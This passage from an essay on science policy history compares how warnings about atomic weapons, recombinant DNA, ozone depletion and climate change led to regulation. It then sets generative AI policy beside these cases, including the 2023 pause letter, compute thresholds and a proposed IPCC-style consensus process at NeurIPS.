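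In May 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third. People could then see the Antarctic ozone hole in a satellite picture. In September 1987, before scientists had settled what caused the hole, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, promising to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

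DuPont had begun to support international limits in 1986. CFCs made up only about 2 percent of its sales, it expected to sell the replacements, and a treaty would bind its foreign competitors too. Historians disagree about how much DuPont's support mattered compared with the evidence from Antarctica. The treaty would be hard to explain without both, since DuPont had opposed limits while the evidence was theoretical, and governments had delayed during that time.

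### The climate

On 23 June 1988, during a heatwave and a severe drought, James Hansen of NASA told a Senate committee that he was 99 percent certain the world's recent warming was a real trend and not chance. He had testified on the subject before to little notice, but this time he was on the front page of *The New York Times*.

Hansen described evidence and left it to others to propose remedies. Days later, scientists and officials at a conference in Toronto called for a 20 percent cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. That November the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) held its first meeting. The panel was not a result of Hansen's warning, because two United Nations agencies had begun planning it the year before.

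Binding limits took much longer. The climate treaty of 1992 contained none. Rich countries accepted legal targets in the Kyoto Protocol of December 1997, but the protocol took effect only in 2005, and the United States never ratified it. Five months before Kyoto, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that exempted developing countries. The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each government choose its own target. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60 percent higher than in 1990.

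Fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy in 1988, and nobody had a cheap replacement. Nearly every household and government depended on them, whereas only a handful of companies made CFCs. Fossil fuel companies also paid for campaigns to make the science look less certain than it was.

### Generative AI beside the earlier cases

The table counts from the Franck Report, the 1973 letter, Molina and Rowland's paper, Hansen's testimony and the pause letter of March 2023.

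| Case | Time to the first binding rule | Unity of the scientists | Measurable evidence | Precision of the request | Who controlled the technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic weapons | 1 year to a US law; 18 to a treaty | Divided over the first bill | Two destroyed cities | High: civilian control | The US government |
| Recombinant DNA | 3 years to the NIH guidelines | Broad, with loud dissent | None | Very high: two types of experiment | University scientists, mostly on public grants |
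| Ozone | Under 4 years to the US aerosol ban; 13 to a treaty | Disputed at first, then broad | Laboratory chemistry; ozone loss from 1985 | High: no CFCs in spray cans | A few chemical companies |
| Climate | 9 years to agree Kyoto; nearly 17 until it took force | Broad by the mid-1990s | Temperature and carbon dioxide records | Low from Hansen, higher from Toronto | Energy companies, governments and everyone who burned fuel |
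| Generative AI | 7 months to Biden's reporting order, since revoked; over 2 years to the EU's duties on models | Divided over which danger mattered most | Good for bias and false text; almost none in 2023 for loss of control | A six-month halt in one letter, no measure in the next | A few companies with private money |

By this count, AI policy followed the warnings quickly, but the count overstates the scientists' influence, because Biden relied on an existing emergency law and the EU already had a bill in progress. The starting dates are also debatable. Counting from the 2021 "Stochastic Parrots" paper puts the EU's rules more than four years after the warning, and counting from the official American climate reports of the 1970s adds another decade to the wait for the Kyoto Protocol.

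Neither good evidence nor being right guaranteed quick regulation. Biologists had no evidence of harm but got national rules in three years, and their fears proved unfounded. Climate scientists had some of the best measurements in the table, and Hansen's warning has held up, but they waited longest for a binding limit.

The last column fits the delays better. Rules came fastest where a few people controlled the technology and could change what they did without losing much. The Truman administration only had to hand its own project to civilians, and biologists only had to wait a few months. A few people also controlled generative AI, which should have made rules easier, but they had an enormous amount to lose by stopping. Five famous cases can't prove a general law, especially because historians have written less about warnings that nobody heeded.

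### Why the biologists' pause held

Berg's group and the signatories of the Future of Life Institute's letter both asked for voluntary restraint. According to the National Library of Medicine, every laboratory observed the biologists' pause, though many scientists protested. It lasted seven months, about as long as the pause the institute asked for, which no laboratory adopted.

The institute had invited the comparison. In 2017 it held a conference on AI at Asilomar, and the pause letter quoted the principles that came out of it. A footnote in the letter also listed technologies that society had held back, including human cloning and heritable changes to human genes, though hardly anybody was earning money from these two.

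Berg's co-signatories on the recombinant DNA letter included Cohen and Boyer, who had done the first experiments of the kind that caused concern. They were asking others to stop work that they were stopping themselves. In *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004), Berg attributes the public's trust to this, because the people raising the alarm had the most to gain from carrying on. Most signatories of the pause letter did not train large models, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign it.

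Biologists were as competitive as AI companies, and one who ignored the pause might have made a discovery first. But scientists get credit for a discovery only by publishing it in enough detail for others to repeat the work, and publishing would have revealed that she had ignored the pause. She would also have risked her next grant, since the NIH funded the vast majority of such research and could withhold its money. An AI company can train a model in private and earn money from it without disclosing how it did so, which means a company that paused could not have checked whether its rivals had paused too. When OpenAI released GPT-4, for example, it would not reveal the model's size or how much computing power it had used to train it.

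The 1974 request was also easier to follow. A biologist could tell from the descriptions of the two types of experiment whether hers was among them, and most other research went on. Everybody knew roughly when the pause would end, because the same people had promised a meeting to decide what should follow. The 2023 signatories asked for a pause on training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", a threshold that nobody outside OpenAI could measure precisely. They also asked companies and outside experts to write safety rules, but did not arrange for anyone to bring them together.

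Timing also helped the biologists. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces how a cloning experiment that John Morrow, one of Berg's students, did with Cohen and Boyer sharpened the conflict between safety and commerce. Stanford applied for a patent on the cloning method in November 1974, during the pause, and in 1976 Boyer co-founded Genentech, the first big company built on it. If Berg's group had waited three years, they would have been asking both professors and investors to stop. In early 2023, by contrast, Microsoft had just promised OpenAI billions of dollars, and Google was hurrying to catch up.

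Berg himself doubted that an Asilomar-style conference would work for stem cells or genetically modified food, where he thought economic self-interest and clashes of deeply held values would doom it to "acrimony and policy stagnation". AI in 2023 had both problems. Companies were competing for a market, and Gebru's group rejected both the pause letter's remedy and its account of what was at stake.

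Some critics reject Asilomar as a model. *Scientific slop*, a 2026 paper on AI-written research, calls it a success in rhetoric and a failure in substance, because molecular biologists dominated it and competitive pressure led the authorities to abandon most restrictions within a decade. The claim about competitive pressure looks unfair. Berg and Singer say that officials relaxed the rules as knowledge about the altered organisms accumulated, and the absence of any documented harm supports their account.

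The criticism that the conference was too narrow is stronger. The radical group Science for the People sent it an open letter demanding that the public take part in such decisions, but the participants did not formally discuss the letter. Berg and Singer write that the organisers deliberately left out the ethics of altering human genes, partly for lack of time and partly because the subject seemed premature. *Time* quoted a critic who compared the scientists to arsonists, and people said much the same about AI executives in 2023. Limiting the agenda to laboratory accidents made agreement possible in four days. The British government similarly concentrated the Bletchley summit on the most advanced models, and left out some of the same kinds of people.

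### The "Oppenheimer moment"

Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer* opened in July 2023, and Nolan told interviewers that leading AI researchers spoke of their own "Oppenheimer moment". Geoffrey Hinton had already made the connection when he spoke to Cade Metz of *The New York Times*. Hinton said that when people used to ask how he could work on something dangerous, he would paraphrase Oppenheimer and say that when something is "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it. He said he had stopped giving that answer.

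In June 2023, a *Columbia Journalism Review* interviewer asked John Mecklin, editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, whether AI developers who warned about their own work were any different from the Manhattan Project veterans who founded the *Bulletin* in 1945. Mecklin didn't object to such warnings and thought they would be useful if they got governments to start managing the technology. The *Bulletin*'s chief executive had gone further a month earlier, in an article headlined "AI Is the Nuclear Bomb of the 21st Century".

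Oppenheimer is an odd hero for people who want to restrain a technology by law. In 1945 he advised against a demonstration of the bomb, and that autumn he supported the May–Johnson bill while colleagues fought it. Leo Szilard, who helped shape the Franck Report and then lobbied Congress, is a closer match for Hinton or Yoshua Bengio. Oppenheimer, as the project's scientific leader and an adviser whom officials trusted, was in a position closer to Sam Altman's.

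The larger difference is who owned the technology. The US government had paid for the bomb and owned the laboratories, factories and uranium, so Congress could change who was in charge by passing a law about government property. To do the same with GPT-4, Congress would have had to regulate or take over private companies. Another difference is that in 1945 everyone knew the bomb worked.

One useful part of the nuclear comparison is the idea of tracking an essential input. Franck's group wanted inspectors to account for every pound of uranium, because nobody could make a bomb without it. AI's closest equivalent is computing power, which American and European officials both used to decide which models companies had to report. In May 2023, Altman and two OpenAI colleagues suggested that the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear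 materials.

But the chips that train a large model also serve many harmless purposes, and the finished model is a set of files, not a metal. Anyone who has the files can copy them almost for free, as people did with Meta's LLaMA. An inspector who has counted every chip can estimate who is able to train a powerful model, but not who already has one.

### An IPCC for artificial intelligence

In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen proposed a world panel on AI modelled on the IPCC. A month later Mustafa Suleyman, who ran Inflection AI, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, called for one in the *Financial Times*. Bengio's International AI Safety Report is the closest equivalent since, though it was never meant to establish a common position for the field.

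In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) argues that the field produces plenty of evidence and that Bengio's report brings it together well, but that nobody is building agreement on what it means. He wants NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, to do this.

His model is the IPCC's procedure. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau chooses authors from among them for expertise and for a balance of regions, genders and disciplines. The authors work in three groups, which cover the physical science, the effects of climate change and ways to limit it. They argue until they agree on a text, without voting. They describe any remaining uncertainty in fixed terms, so "very likely", for example, means a probability of at least 90 percent. Governments can ask for changes to the summary, but the scientists can veto any that misstate the science.

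Bommasani proposes three cheap trials at NeurIPS:

- a working group that meets all year and reports at the conference;
- a section for papers that survey scientists' opinions or reconcile conflicting studies;
- a debate in the main programme, with surveys of participants before and after the conference.

He would start with two narrow questions that policy already depends on. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them by methods "reflecting the state of the art", but scientists have not agreed which tests those are. Governments also need a measure for deciding which models a law should cover. Some researchers defend using computing power, others think it a poor guide to danger, and others would use it only alongside another measure. The American and European computing thresholds differed tenfold, and neither reflected a scientific consensus.

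These are good questions to start with because people who disagree about extinction can still agree that a particular test doesn't measure what it is meant to. Bommasani makes this point in reply to colleagues who think the field is too divided. He answers those who object that policy is not the conference's job by pointing out that NeurIPS already accepts policy papers and that its scope has been growing since 1987.

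He is less convincing about industry influence. He concedes that NeurIPS depends heavily on funding from AI companies and that many of its leaders and participants have ties to them, and he suggests managing this much as the conference handles conflicts of interest in reviewing papers. That system keeps a reviewer away from a particular paper, but here a large share of the scientists would be judging rules for their own employers. The IPCC would have had trouble persuading people if as many of its authors had come from oil companies.

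The 16,000 people who attended in 2024 were also mostly specialists in building and studying AI systems, which is the right expertise for deciding whether a test works. Two of the IPCC's three working groups deal with how climate change affects people and what governments can do about it. The same work on AI would need economists, lawyers and people who study work and discrimination.

Bommasani also reports the objection that the IPCC may play down extreme possibilities because it seeks consensus, and scientists agree most easily on numerical estimates of expected outcomes. He adds that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. A NeurIPS process might therefore produce useful agreement on testing and thresholds but very little on loss of control, the risk Hinton and Bengio most wanted governments to consider.

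The climate record is a further reason for caution. Bommasani links the IPCC closely to the Kyoto and Paris agreements and credits it with broad changes in practice around the world. The IPCC has also made the science hard for governments to ignore. But scientists agreed well before governments adopted binding limits, and their agreement did not bring about those limits by itself. People who want rules on AI soon are therefore citing the precedent that took the longest of the four.

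The ozone treaty may be a better precedent. Its signatories first agreed to halve CFC use and to reassess the treaty's limits at least every four years based on expert reviews. As the evidence improved, they agreed in 1990 to ban CFCs, and in 1992 they moved the ban forward to 1996 for rich countries. The AI Act's scientific panel and adjustable computing threshold are a modest version of this arrangement.
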